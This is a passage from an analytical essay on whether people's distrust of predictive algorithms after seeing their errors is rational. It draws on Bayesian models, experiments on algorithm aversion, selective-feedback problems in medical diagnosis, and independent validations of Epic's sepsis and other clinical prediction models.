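In the lower half of the table, the human ends up ahead, and can stay ahead even after getting fewer cases right than the algorithm. If the human gets 5 out of 10 right and the algorithm 6, the estimates are 68 percent for the human and 65 percent for the algorithm. If both continue at those rates, the person comparing them will still slightly favor the human after 80 cases and will favor the algorithm after 90. Someone who watches an algorithm win over 10 or 15 rounds and then bets on the human is therefore not always irrational.

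A person can justify a belief as firm as Beta(70, 30) by seeing about a hundred similar cases and learning how they turned out. A radiologist who has checked years of her own readings against later biopsies may have such a belief about her own accuracy. The participants in the 2015 studies could hardly have had grounds for one. Those in the laboratory were in their early twenties on average, and few had probably spent much time predicting the careers of business students from eight facts. Everyone has a lot of experience with people, but that doesn't show them how accurate they are at such predictions.

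Participants' answers also suggest that their beliefs about themselves weren't very firm. In Study 1, Dietvorst and colleagues asked them how often they thought each forecaster came within five percentiles of the truth. The bonuses show how often each actually did.

| Share of forecasts within five percentiles | Model | Participant |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate by people who had seen neither | 47% | 37% |
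| Estimate by people who had seen only that forecaster | 28% | 27% |
| Estimate by people who had seen both | 37% | 32% |
| Actual share | 18% | 14% |

Participants greatly overestimated both their own accuracy and the model's, and practice brought both estimates closer to the truth. By this measure, their loss of confidence in the model was a correction. After making 15 forecasts, people also rated their own accuracy ten points lower than the control group rated its own, though this change hardly appears in the five-point confidence ratings. A belief as firm as one based on a hundred cases would have moved about three points. Participants who had seen both forecasters still rated the model as more accurate, at 37 percent to their own 32 percent, yet most of them bet on themselves.

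The larger airline study better supports the claim that losing confidence in the algorithm is an error. People who had seen no forecasts guessed that the model would miss a state's rank by 5.1 places on average and that they themselves would miss by 8.1, close to the true figures of about 4.3 and 8.3. People who watched both forecasters saw the model miss by an average of 4.4 places and themselves by 8.3, but afterwards estimated the averages at 6.5 and 8.3. They recalled their own error accurately and overestimated the model's by about half. No roughly accurate starting belief justifies this, because the forecasts they saw confirmed what they would otherwise have thought. The smaller airline study did not repeat the pattern. Its control group guessed that the model would miss by 7.5 places, while people who had watched both forecasters guessed 6.1, which was closer to the truth.

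### Whether a machine's error says more than a person's

One argument for losing confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person is that the algorithm's mistakes are more likely to recur. A fixed formula gives the same forecast whenever it gets the same facts. If it misjudges an applicant because it gives too much weight to her test scores, it will misjudge similar applicants in the same way. A person who makes the same mistake may have been tired, and may not repeat it the next day.

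A fixed formula repeats its successes as well as its errors. If one case is strong evidence of how a machine will do in future, then a correct forecast should raise confidence in the machine more than it would raise confidence in a person. In the Beta model, a single forecast changes the estimate more when the starting belief is less firm. With a starting belief of Beta(1.8, 0.2), one wrong forecast lowers the estimate from 90 to 60 percent, and one right forecast raises it to about 93. With the firmer Beta(70, 30), either result moves the estimate by less than one point.

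The drop from 90 to 60 is much bigger than the rise to 93, but failures are also much rarer. Someone who holds this belief expects nine successes for each failure, and nine rises of 3.3 points cancel one fall of 30. A rational person can never expect that watching an algorithm will, on average, lower her confidence in it, because if she did, she should lower it now. When a whole group comes away less confident, either its members expected too much at the start, as in the student task, or they are misreading the evidence.

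In some tasks, an error is also weak evidence about any forecaster's ability. Success in business school depends on much that no application contains. The model's correlation of .53 means that it accounted for about 28 percent of the variation in students' results, so it was bound to miss often, and its misses were not evidence of a fixable defect. Mistakes that an onlooker can recognize as foolish are more informative. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, by Johannes Müller-Trede, Gwendolin Sajons and Elena Shvartsman, defines blatant mistakes as those that even people with little expertise confidently identify as mistakes. As the title indicates, people also avoid human advisers after seeing them make such mistakes. This is reasonable if failure on an easy case predicts failure on harder ones, which is a safer assumption about people than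 about AI.

A different argument is that people learn from their errors and algorithms don't. Participants in the 2015 studies thought the human forecaster was better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. They rated the human between 3.7 and 3.9 for learning from mistakes, on a five-point scale where 3 meant no difference, and about the same for improving with practice. They thought the model was better at weighing information consistently. In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people avoid algorithmic advice partly because they assume that algorithms can't learn from mistakes, which is often false. Telling people that an algorithm can learn made them more willing to use it.

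It can make sense to stay with a person who has a worse record than an algorithm if the person will improve and the algorithm won't, but the improvement has to come soon enough to matter. In Study 2, participants missed by 29.1 percentiles on average during the 15 practice rounds, with feedback after each, and by 28.6 in the ten rounds that counted. The model missed by 22.6 in both. In the airline studies only one forecast counted, so there were no later rounds in which learning could help.

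### Experiments in which people react more evenly

Other experiments have found people more even-handed than the 2015 results suggest. In *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022), which reported two experiments on statistical prediction tasks, people turned away from an AI as its reported error grew, but the aversion vanished when the AI's error was small or the human forecaster's was large. A later version, subtitled *When Do People Abandon AI After Seeing It Err?*, adds that people did not abandon the AI when they learned that it and the human had made the same error. They abandoned it when its error was larger than they expected from a human, but not when it was merely larger than they had expected from the AI. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* describes participants as "quite rationally updating" their view of which forecaster was more competent.

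That is how the person with the beliefs Beta(18, 2) and Beta(6, 4) behaves. She is disappointed in the algorithm but keeps using it, because her bet depends on whether it is still the better of the two. However, these participants were told the past error, while those in the 2015 studies had to add up errors from a string of cases. The larger airline study suggests that people can make mistakes when adding up errors. Such mistakes would explain why people choose better when they are told both forecasters' average errors, though none of these studies compared the two kinds of feedback directly.

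Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people online the same 24 sequences of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure. Some participants learned that the sequences were an AI model's predictions of stock prices, some that they were a human's, and some that they came from rolls of dice against an unknown threshold. After each sequence, participants said whether they would count on the next outcome being a success. The analysis covered 810 participants, leaving out the fastest and slowest.

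Each sequence had a mirror image with every success and failure swapped, so Herold and colleagues could measure how strongly each person responded to a good record. Moving from a mostly failed record to a mostly successful one raised the share of people who counted on the next outcome by 61 percentage points for the human, 56 for the AI and 30 for the dice. The difference between the human and the AI was not significant in a simple test, but it was in a regression that used every decision. In that regression, people reacted more strongly to the human's record, and those who saw mostly failures were more forgiving of the AI. If participants had believed that a machine's errors are more informative than a person's, both differences should have been reversed.

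A second stage of the experiment fits the 2015 results better. Participants chose whether to judge one last sequence from an AI or from a human. About four in five of those who had seen only dice picked the AI, as did a similar share of those who had seen human sequences. Among those who had seen AI sequences, the share was 47 percent if they had just heard that their own guesses were poor and 65 percent if they had heard that they were good. Half of the outcomes in the 24 sequences were successes, whatever the source. Seeing this middling record seems to have lowered people's opinion of the AI but not of the human, as one would expect if people start with high expectations of AI and modest ones of humans. However, participants were only choosing whose record to judge next, and some may have wanted a change.

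Unlike those two experiments, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) asked people to estimate the AI's accuracy after every case. The 240 American participants worked through ten questions in each of three tasks with a simulated AI. The AI was right 30 percent of the time at finding grammatical errors, 60 percent at planning trips and 90 percent at answering questions about pictures. After each question, participants saw the right answer and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right.

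Biswas and colleagues measured how firm each person's starting belief was by asking what they would think if the AI's next answer were right and if it were wrong. Someone who starts at 70 percent and would move to 76 or to 56 holds a belief as firm as one based on four cases, because a fifth case would move it a fifth of the way to 100 or to 0. The researchers could then compare each later change with what Bayes' rule prescribes given that person's starting belief. On average, people moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have, so they reacted too weakly to the AI's successes and errors taken together. The experiment had no human forecaster for comparison, so it can't show whether they would have moved even less for a person.

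Participants also carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. Ten more points of confidence at the end of one task went with about three or four more points at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues treat a full reset between tasks as the rational standard. That standard seems too strict when a single system does all three tasks, since poor performance on one may be some evidence about the others.

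*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) offers weaker evidence of a sharper reaction (a DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the outcomes people are trying to predict). The paper counts a recommendation as an obvious mistake if it contradicted a belief the person held with near certainty and left that belief almost unchanged. After such a recommendation, people revised their beliefs on the next task in 10.7 percent of cases, compared with 22.0 percent otherwise. But people who seldom revise their beliefs account for most of these cases, so the lower figure may reflect their general reluctance to revise rather than a reaction to the mistake. The paper calls the evidence only suggestive.

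Lin's *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion* is the most direct challenge to the 2015 explanation. Lin analyzed 221,000 decisions about insulin doses by diabetes patients. Patients used the algorithm less after it made a mistake, but their use of it rose by more after they made a mistake themselves, which is the opposite of what Dietvorst and colleagues found. In a laboratory experiment, Lin found that people reacted more strongly to the algorithm's mistakes than to human ones when they made a single choice, as the 2015 participants did for all their paid forecasts. The pattern reversed when people chose repeatedly.

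Many real decisions resemble the second case, so the 2015 findings may overstate how much an algorithm's errors reduce people's confidence in it over months of use. Perhaps people who can change their minds every day are more willing to try the algorithm again. The patients also had a lot at stake and were used to the algorithm, unlike students who had first seen a model minutes before.

### Early errors and late errors

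The Beta model also predicts that a person's estimate depends on how many forecasts were right and how many were wrong, but not on their order, which experiments can test. Suppose a person begins with Beta(9, 1), an estimate of 90 percent. If the algorithm's first forecast is wrong, her estimate drops by 8 points to 82 percent. If the algorithm first gets 20 right and then errs, her estimate drops by only 3 points, from 97 to 94 percent, because she knows the algorithm better by then. But if the first forecast is wrong and the next 20 are right, she also ends at 94 percent, so by then the early error should have no more influence than the late one.

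Kim, Yang and Zhang (2023), in *When Algorithms Err*, ran two experiments on how the timing of an error affects people's reliance on an algorithm. A substantial error caused a large and lasting drop in reliance when people had just started using the algorithm. After extended use, a substantial error had a smaller effect that soon wore off. A rational person would also react more strongly to an early error. The lasting drop is harder to defend, since later successes should have made up for the early failure.

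The order of an algorithm's errors and successes could reasonably matter if the algorithm changes, for instance when its developer updates it. A late error should then matter more than an early one, because recent forecasts are the better guide. Another possibility is that people who stop relying on an algorithm also stop paying attention to it, and so miss the successes that would have restored their confidence. They would have failed to collect evidence, but their inference from the evidence they had could still be sound.

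Kim and colleagues also found that the timing of an error no longer had a significant effect when people had more control over how they used the algorithm's predictions. More control shouldn't change how accurate people think the algorithm is, so the lasting effect of an early error may depend less on what they believe than on what they are willing to do when they can only accept the algorithm or drop it.

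Showing people an algorithm's weaknesses early to help them use it more wisely can therefore backfire. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) had 234 people examine an AI's performance critically in a debugging exercise meant to help them judge when to trust it. Reliance on the AI fell but did not become more appropriate. He and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI's weakness early may be the reason.

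### Equal confidence, unequal bets

In the 2015 studies, most people who rated their confidence in the model and in the human equally bet on the human, especially if they had seen the model perform. Even a generous account of how people learn does not explain this result. People generally chose the model only if they were more confident in it than in the human, but differences in confidence did not fully account for the effect of having seen it perform.

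A person who thinks two forecasters are equally good expects to lose nothing by choosing either, so her choice isn't an error. But if people had no preference, they should have split about evenly between the two, and they didn't.

The way confidence was measured may be part of the explanation. A five-point scale is so coarse that two people who both rate each forecaster "3" may still favor different forecasters. In all five studies, the researchers asked about confidence only after participants had chosen whose forecasts to bet on, and some participants may have adjusted their answers to fit that choice. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that the scale may not capture people's full disdain for a model they have seen err.

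The hope of making a perfect forecast themselves doesn't explain why people lose confidence in a model after seeing it err. Dietvorst and Bharti later found that this hope matters in unpredictable tasks, but in the larger airline study every group thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right. Among the people who thought so, 63 percent of those who hadn't seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 55 percent of those who had.

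A better candidate explanation is that people have a steady preference for the human forecaster but lower their estimate of the model's lead. In Antoniou's model, evidence about the work changes beliefs but not dislikes. In Study 1, the control group's answers implied that the model would earn them about 95 cents more than their own forecasts. Participants who had seen both forecasters thought it would earn them about 51 cents more. Someone willing to give up 70 cents to back her own judgment should therefore choose the model at the first estimate and herself at the second. She would still think the model forecasts better, and her preference for her own judgment would be unchanged. On this account, the aversion exists before people see the model err, and seeing the errors reduces the expected advantage that had outweighed it.

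Study 4 complicates this account, because its participants chose between the model and a stranger and had no judgment of their own to defend. They bet on the model more often than participants in Study 1 did, which suggests that some of the preference in Study 1 was for people's own forecasts. But seeing the model perform still made them less likely to bet on it, so if the account is right, some people must also prefer a stranger's forecasts to a formula's. Dietvorst and colleagues did not measure how much participants would pay to bet on a human, so we can't tell from the data whether they had such a preference or a distrust of the model that didn't show up in their confidence ratings.

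## Why a person may never learn whether the algorithm is better

Participants in the 2015 studies saw the true outcome after every practice forecast, but people at work often don't. A doctor might examine skin lesions with the help of an algorithm that classifies each one as malignant or benign. She learns which it was if she orders a biopsy, but otherwise she usually hears nothing unless the lesion was a cancer and the patient comes back sicker. She therefore finds out about most of the algorithm's false alarms, but rarely about the cancers it missed or the harmless lesions it got right.

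Under selective feedback, a person sees the outcomes of only some decisions, and her own choices determine which. Medical researchers call this verification bias, because doctors verify a test's result only in some patients. Computer scientists call it the selective labels problem. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) describe it as past decisions hiding what would have happened in certain cases, and give patient diagnosis as one example. Bail is another, since courts see whether a defendant reoffends only if they release him (*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, 2026).

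People who get no feedback seem unable to tell good advisers from bad ones. In the four experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants adjusted their reliance to an adviser's quality over repeated conversations only if the researchers told them the right answers. When participants were unsure of the answer, advisers were as persuasive when arguing for false claims as for true ones. But the doctor does get some feedback, so one might expect her to learn, if more slowly.

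### The doctor's belief about the algorithm

In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) use a mathematical model of a person who supervises an algorithm to show that this expectation can fail. In their example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. The algorithm is either better or worse than she is, and she doesn't know which. She assigns probability b to its being better. For each patient, she forms her own impression, sees the algorithm's classification, and combines the two by Bayes' rule. She orders a biopsy if the resulting chance of cancer reaches some threshold r. She revises b only after a biopsy, when she can compare the result with the algorithm's classification.

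Suppose that 10 percent of lesions are malignant and that the doctor orders a biopsy when the chance of cancer is at least 10 percent. She correctly recognizes 80 percent of malignant lesions and 80 percent of benign ones. The better type of algorithm recognizes 90 percent of each, and the worse type recognizes 60 percent of malignant lesions and 70 percent of benign ones. Her mistakes are unrelated to the algorithm's.

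Her belief matters when she and the algorithm disagree. With these numbers, she follows the algorithm if b is above 64 percent and her own impression if b is below 55 percent. In between, she orders a biopsy if either of them suspects cancer.

Each biopsy changes the odds that the algorithm is the better type. The size of the change is the probability of the algorithm's classification under the better type divided by its probability under the worse type:

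| Biopsy result | Algorithm's classification | Odds that it is the better type |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant | Malignant | × 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 |
| Malignant | Benign | × 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 |
| Benign | Malignant | × 0.1/0.3 = 0.33 |
| Benign | Benign | × 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 |

If she starts out 75 percent confident that the algorithm is better (odds of 3 to 1), a correctly identified cancer raises her confidence to 82 percent. A false alarm instead lowers it to 50 percent, and she goes back to her own judgment.

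### Why she can hesitate forever

Suppose the algorithm is the better type and she follows it. Among 100 patients, it classifies 9 of the 10 malignant lesions and 9 of the 90 benign ones as malignant. She orders 18 biopsies, and half of them find no cancer. She gets no result for the 81 benign lesions it classified correctly. Each of the nine correct alarms multiplies the odds that the algorithm is the better type by 1.5, and each of the nine false alarms divides them by 3, so together they would cut the odds by a factor of 512.

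She stops following the algorithm long before that. Once b is below 55 percent, she orders biopsies for the lesions she herself suspects, on average 8 malignant and 18 benign ones in every 100 patients. Now she also gets results for lesions that the algorithm classified as benign. The algorithm is right about 7 of the 8 malignant lesions and 16 of the 18 benign ones, so the odds rise about fiftyfold per 100 patients. Her confidence recovers, she follows the algorithm again, and the false alarms bring her confidence back down. This cycle never ends, however many patients she sees. In every 100 patients for whom she uses her own judgment, she misses one more cancer than the algorithm would have and orders nine more biopsies of benign lesions.

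The reverse mistake is possible when the condition is common. Suppose that 70 percent of the lesions she sees are malignant, and that they lie so deep in the body that she wants a 70 percent chance of cancer before she risks a biopsy. Suppose also that she trusts the algorithm but it is the worse type. Among 100 patients, it classifies lesions as malignant in 42 of the 70 who have cancer and 9 of the 30 who don't. She orders 51 biopsies and finds cancer in 82 percent of them. She does not count the 28 cancers that the algorithm missed, twice as many as she would have missed herself, so her odds that it is the better type rise more than a thousandfold.

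De Véricourt and Gurkan work out what happens to b in the long run, where p is the share of cases in which acting is right:

| Doctor's rule | Algorithm is better | Algorithm is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Always uses her own judgment | b → 1 | b → 0 |
| Always follows the algorithm | b → 1 if p > p_B, b → 0 if p < p_B | b → 1 if p > p_W, b → 0 if p < p_W |
| Follows whichever her belief favors | b → 1 if p > p_B, otherwise never settles | b → 0 if p ≤ p_W, otherwise may end at 0 or 1 |

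The two cutoffs come from the average change in the logarithm of the odds per patient while she follows the algorithm:

p·α·ln(α_B/α_W) + (1 − p)·(1 − β)·ln((1 − β_B)/(1 − β_W))

Here α is the share of malignant lesions that the algorithm recognizes and β the share of benign ones, with subscripts for the better and the worse type. The first term is the credit for correct alarms and the second the penalty for false ones. The sum is zero at p_B with the better type's accuracy and at p_W with the worse type's, which are 23 and 58 percent in the example. When a condition is rare, even a good algorithm raises many false alarms for each cancer, while when it is common, even a mediocre algorithm is usually right when it raises an alarm.

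In de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, a doctor who always uses her own judgment learns whether the algorithm is better, provided she still looks at its classification, because she can check the cases she herself suspects. She goes wrong in the periods when she follows the algorithm and can check only the cases it flags. The press release from their business school, ESMT Berlin, instead warns that consistently overriding the algorithm can reinforce biased learning.

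However, she learns the truth from her own cases only because the model assumes that her mistakes and the algorithm's are unrelated. If the benign lesions that fool her also tend to fool the algorithm, it will be less accurate on the benign lesions she checks than on benign lesions in general. If the better type recognized only 70 percent of the benign lesions she wrongly suspected, its record on those lesions would look just like the worse type's.

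### What mistrust changes

A doctor who starts out doubting the algorithm can still change her mind. If b is 5 percent at first, she goes by her own judgment and, in the model, collects the evidence that would correct her. When the algorithm is better, whether she uses it in the long run doesn't depend on her starting belief, as long as she didn't completely rule out that it was better. When it is worse and the condition is common, a low starting belief tends to keep her from adopting it.

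De Véricourt and Gurkan also consider a doctor who gives her own opinion more weight than Bayes' rule allows when she decides on a biopsy. Up to a point, this makes her override the algorithm more often but doesn't change the long-run results. Past that point, she would use her own judgment even if she were certain that the algorithm was better. She would then eventually learn that it was better, but still not follow it.

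Overweighting the algorithm's errors does more damage. In the clinic where 10 percent of lesions are malignant, a doctor still wavers, as before, if she gives each error up to about 2.3 times its proper weight in the log odds. If she gives errors more weight than that, she eventually becomes permanently convinced that the algorithm is worse when it is actually better, even though she keeps checking it against her own biopsies.

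In the clinic where 70 percent of lesions are malignant, the same bias can help. A doctor there who gives errors between about 1.7 and 2.6 times their proper weight learns the truth about either type of algorithm, because her overreaction to the errors she sees makes up for the missed cancers she never hears about. A strong reaction to errors can therefore correct a person's belief if the hidden cases are mostly failures, but can distort it further if they are mostly successes.

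### Rational people who never find out

The doctor in the model reasons correctly about the cases she checks but ignores the rest, which an ideal reasoner would not do. In the clinic with few cancers, the better algorithm would classify 18 lesions in 100 as malignant and the worse one 33, so she could tell which one she has by counting malignant classifications, without any biopsies. In an appendix, de Véricourt and Gurkan show that a doctor who also applies Bayes' rule to unchecked cases always learns the truth. In the example, giving those cases 37 percent of full weight is enough.

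A doctor can learn from counting alarms only if she knows how common cancer is among her patients, how accurate she is herself, and how accurate each type of algorithm would be. Otherwise, she can't tell whether there were fewer alarms because the algorithm is more accurate or because her patients were healthier that month. By the standard of Hullman and colleagues, she isn't making an error if she learns only from biopsies, because she lacks the information to do better.

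An older proof shows that even an ideal reasoner can fail to learn. It concerns the two-armed bandit, a problem named after a slot machine with two levers that pay out at different, unknown rates. Pulling a lever gives the player a payoff and information about that lever only. The player must trade off exploration, trying each lever to find the best, against exploitation, playing the one that seems best (Bergemann and Välimäki, *Bandit Problems*). *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) applied this problem to a seller who doesn't know how many customers will buy at each price. It showed that even a seller who experiments in the best possible way may settle permanently on the worse price.

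Suppose the doctor sees the algorithm's answer only if she uses it in place of her own judgment, and always learns the outcome. She is right 70 percent of the time. The algorithm is right either 80 or 50 percent of the time, and she thinks these equally likely. She therefore expects it to be right 65 percent of the time on the next case, 5 points below her own accuracy. If she values each later case at 95 percent of the one before, the algorithm is still worth trying, because she may learn that it is better and use it from then on.

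If the algorithm's first three answers are all wrong, the odds that it is the good one fall from 1 to 0.4³ = 0.064, a probability of about 6 percent. Trying it again would lower her chance of being right on the next case by about 18 points. If the algorithm is good, using it would raise her chance by 10 points on each later case, and all the later cases together count as much as 19 cases today. Multiplied by 6 percent, that gain is about 11 points, which is less than the 18 she would lose, so she should stop using it. She then sees no more of its answers, and her belief stays at 6 percent.

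A good algorithm gets its first three answers wrong less than 1 percent of the time, but other unlucky runs also end in rejection. While a good algorithm is in use, the user's odds against it, averaged over all possible runs, stay at their starting value of 1 to 1. She quits by the time they pass 10 to 1, and since a wrong answer multiplies them by 2.5, they are never above 25 to 1 when she quits. She must therefore reject a good algorithm in at least 1 run in 25. Her beliefs and her decision to quit are correct given what she has seen, yet someone who knew the algorithm's real accuracy would see her turn down the better adviser every day.

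### Whether she should care about learning

The biopsy model assumes that the doctor cares only about her current patient, which De Véricourt and Gurkan justify by the high stakes. But a doctor who expects to see thousands of patients has a reason to order an extra biopsy now and then to find out whether the algorithm was right.

A person who gives some weight to the future may still never learn whether the algorithm is better. The economist McLennan and a coauthor study problems in which one action reveals nothing, as not ordering a biopsy does here. They show that if a person who considers only the present can get stuck on that action, so can a person who gives the future a small enough weight. More patience makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Francetich and Kreps (2023) note in *Choosing a Good Toolkit II* that in the standard bandit problem, as long as the player values later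 rewards less than present ones, there is always some chance that her best strategy will lead her to settle on an inferior option.

The bandit problem also leaves out the fact that an extra biopsy can harm the patient, while the doctor is the one who learns from it. In the clinic with few cancers, when the doctor and the algorithm both classify a lesion as benign, the chance of cancer is about 0.3 percent if the algorithm is the better type and 1.6 percent if it is the worse type. By the doctor's own threshold, a biopsy at either risk would do this patient more harm than good, and the benefit would go to later patients. A doctor who refuses to order it is treating her patient properly, even if she never learns whether the algorithm is better.

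Hospitals can also get this information by calling back a random sample of patients after a year, whether or not anyone suspected cancer, and recording who developed it. In the model, a doctor who learns the outcome for every patient always learns which type the algorithm is. With the example's numbers, 36 randomly chosen patients would on average be enough to raise the odds that the algorithm is the better type from even to 100 to 1. A real evaluation needs far more patients, because the evaluators can't assume that the algorithm has one of just two accuracies, and 36 patients would include only three or four with cancer.

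The doctor also has to count the random checks correctly. Suppose she follows the better algorithm, and the hospital randomly checks some of the patients the algorithm classified as benign. If she simply adds these results to those of her biopsies, her belief will keep drifting the wrong way unless the hospital checks at least about a third of these patients. If it checks one in twenty, she should count each result twenty times, because it also stands for nineteen patients nobody checked.

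In a randomized trial, no single doctor has to learn from her own patients whether the algorithm is better. The hospital assigns some patients to doctors who use their own judgment and others to doctors who follow the algorithm, then records the outcomes of everyone in both groups. The comparison is harder for researchers who have only existing records. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that the person whose decisions determined which outcomes were observed may have known things that the records leave out. The data may then show only a range for the difference in performance between person and algorithm.

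Records from several doctors can narrow that range. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) observes that a patient whom one doctor leaves unchecked might have had a biopsy under another. If patients are assigned to doctors more or less by chance, biopsies by the doctors who order more of them provide some of the outcomes that the others never see. But lesions that no doctor would biopsy still go unchecked, and those may include the cancers that only the algorithm would have caught.

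## Doubting algorithms that were never properly tested

A hospital that can't tell from its own records whether an algorithm beats its doctors has only the seller's claim that it does. In experiments, the person and the algorithm usually do exactly the same task, and the researchers give participants concrete evidence that the algorithm does it better. Lowens argues in *Accuracy Is Not Enough* that choosing the human under those conditions is irrational, but that it would be a mistake to conclude that all algorithm aversion is. Outside the laboratory, the person and the algorithm rarely do quite the same task, and the concrete evidence is often missing.

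Researchers also call it aversion when people distrust an algorithm that was never properly tested, but whether that distrust is a mistake depends on how often such algorithms turn out to be good. Earlier products give a rough idea of how often that happens.

### One error from a doubtful tool

Suppose that half of the diagnostic tools on the market are right 85 percent of the time and the other half 65 percent, and that every seller promises 85. A doctor who is right 75 percent of the time gets one of these tools. Before she has seen it work, she should expect it to be right 75 percent of the time, the average of 85 and 65, so it starts level with her. Then it makes a mistake. By Bayes' rule, the chance that she has one of the good tools is now

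(0.5 × 0.15) / (0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.35) = 0.30

Her estimate of the tool's accuracy falls to 0.30 × 85 + 0.70 × 65 = 71 percent, which is below her own accuracy. If she has to choose between the tool's judgment and her own, she should drop the tool after a single error.

If she keeps checking the tool's answers, she can come to trust it again. Each right answer multiplies the odds that the tool is good by 85/65, or about 1.31.

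| What she has seen | Chance that the tool is good | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 75% |
| One error | 30% | 71% |
| One error, then three right answers | 49% | 74.8% |
| One error, then four right answers | 56% | 76.1% |

An error counts against the tool slightly more than three right answers count for it, so after four successes in a row she should follow it again. Good tools give nearly six right answers for every error and bad ones fewer than two, so if she keeps watching and weighs the results properly, she will eventually judge either kind correctly.

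The starting belief matters as much in this simpler calculation as it did with the Beta priors used earlier. Suppose an experimenter has given a participant good reason to think that nine in ten such tools are good. One error lowers the chance that hers is good only to 79 percent and its expected accuracy to 81 percent, and she should go back to her own judgment only after three errors in a row. She would therefore be wrong to drop the tool after one error in the laboratory, although doing so is right in the clinic.

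The argument for quitting so early holds only if the doctor can see the tool's answers without following them. If she can't, she is in the position of the bandit player, and with thousands of cases ahead it would be worth trying the tool again. The argument also requires that she rely on either her own judgment or the tool for all her cases. If she can choose case by case, and her mistakes and the tool's are unrelated, she should still follow the tool whenever she is less than 71 percent sure of her own answer.

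The figure of one good tool in two is hypothetical. A real doctor has to estimate the share of tools that are good, and the most thoroughly studied example is discouraging.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software to American hospitals, along with models that make predictions from the records. In 2018 it released a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops the condition than to a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model has 1.

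Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019, about 7 percent of which involved sepsis. They measured an AUROC of 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 18 percent of all hospitalizations and still missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. The model caught only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients flagged.

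Epic's figure differs partly because Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical and surveillance criteria. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the team says that Epic's analysis isn't wrong but that its definition isn't the one that matters to patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports Epic's reply that a higher alert threshold suits clinicians better and that its customers can see the formula. A higher threshold would have cut the false alarms but missed more than 67 percent of the cases. It also wouldn't have changed the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

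In a later, harsher test, researchers used only data from before patients with sepsis had received treatment or tests, and the model did no better than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The model's inputs include antibiotics, which a doctor orders because she already suspects an infection. Some of its alerts are therefore based on her own suspicion, and she should give them almost no weight even when they are correct, because they add nothing to what she knew. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the model on 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. It caught 14.7 percent of sepsis cases, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

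These results all concern the first version. In November 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals train on their own patients using a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, and it beat the first version at every site. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis, its AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90.

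The new model still raises many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, between 13 and 26 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. To find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours, staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts. Because the alerts were live during the study, they may have prompted some of the orders for cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. The researchers think this effect was small, since sepsis rates didn't change when the new model was introduced. The study didn't measure whether the model saved lives.

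A doctor who distrusts the second version because of the 2021 study is relying on evidence about a different model. Her doubts would be reasonable at a hospital that still uses the first version. More than 100 health care organizations were still using it in August 2025.

Sepsis is only one of the predictions that Epic sells. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled the independent tests of its tools that appeared between 2018 and August 2025:

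| What the tool predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | AUROC in independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death within the coming months | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

One tool matched its advertised figure, one fell slightly short and three fell well short. Patel and colleagues suspect that hospitals are less likely to publish poor results. If so, the real figures would be lower. But researchers may prefer to test tools they already doubt, which would make the tools look worse than they are.

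The table is good evidence about how far to trust a seller's number, but weaker evidence about whether to use the tool, because it compares each tool's performance with what the seller advertised, not with how well doctors do. A readmission score of 0.70 might fall short of the advertised figure and still be better than a discharge nurse's prediction.

### Why published accuracy runs high

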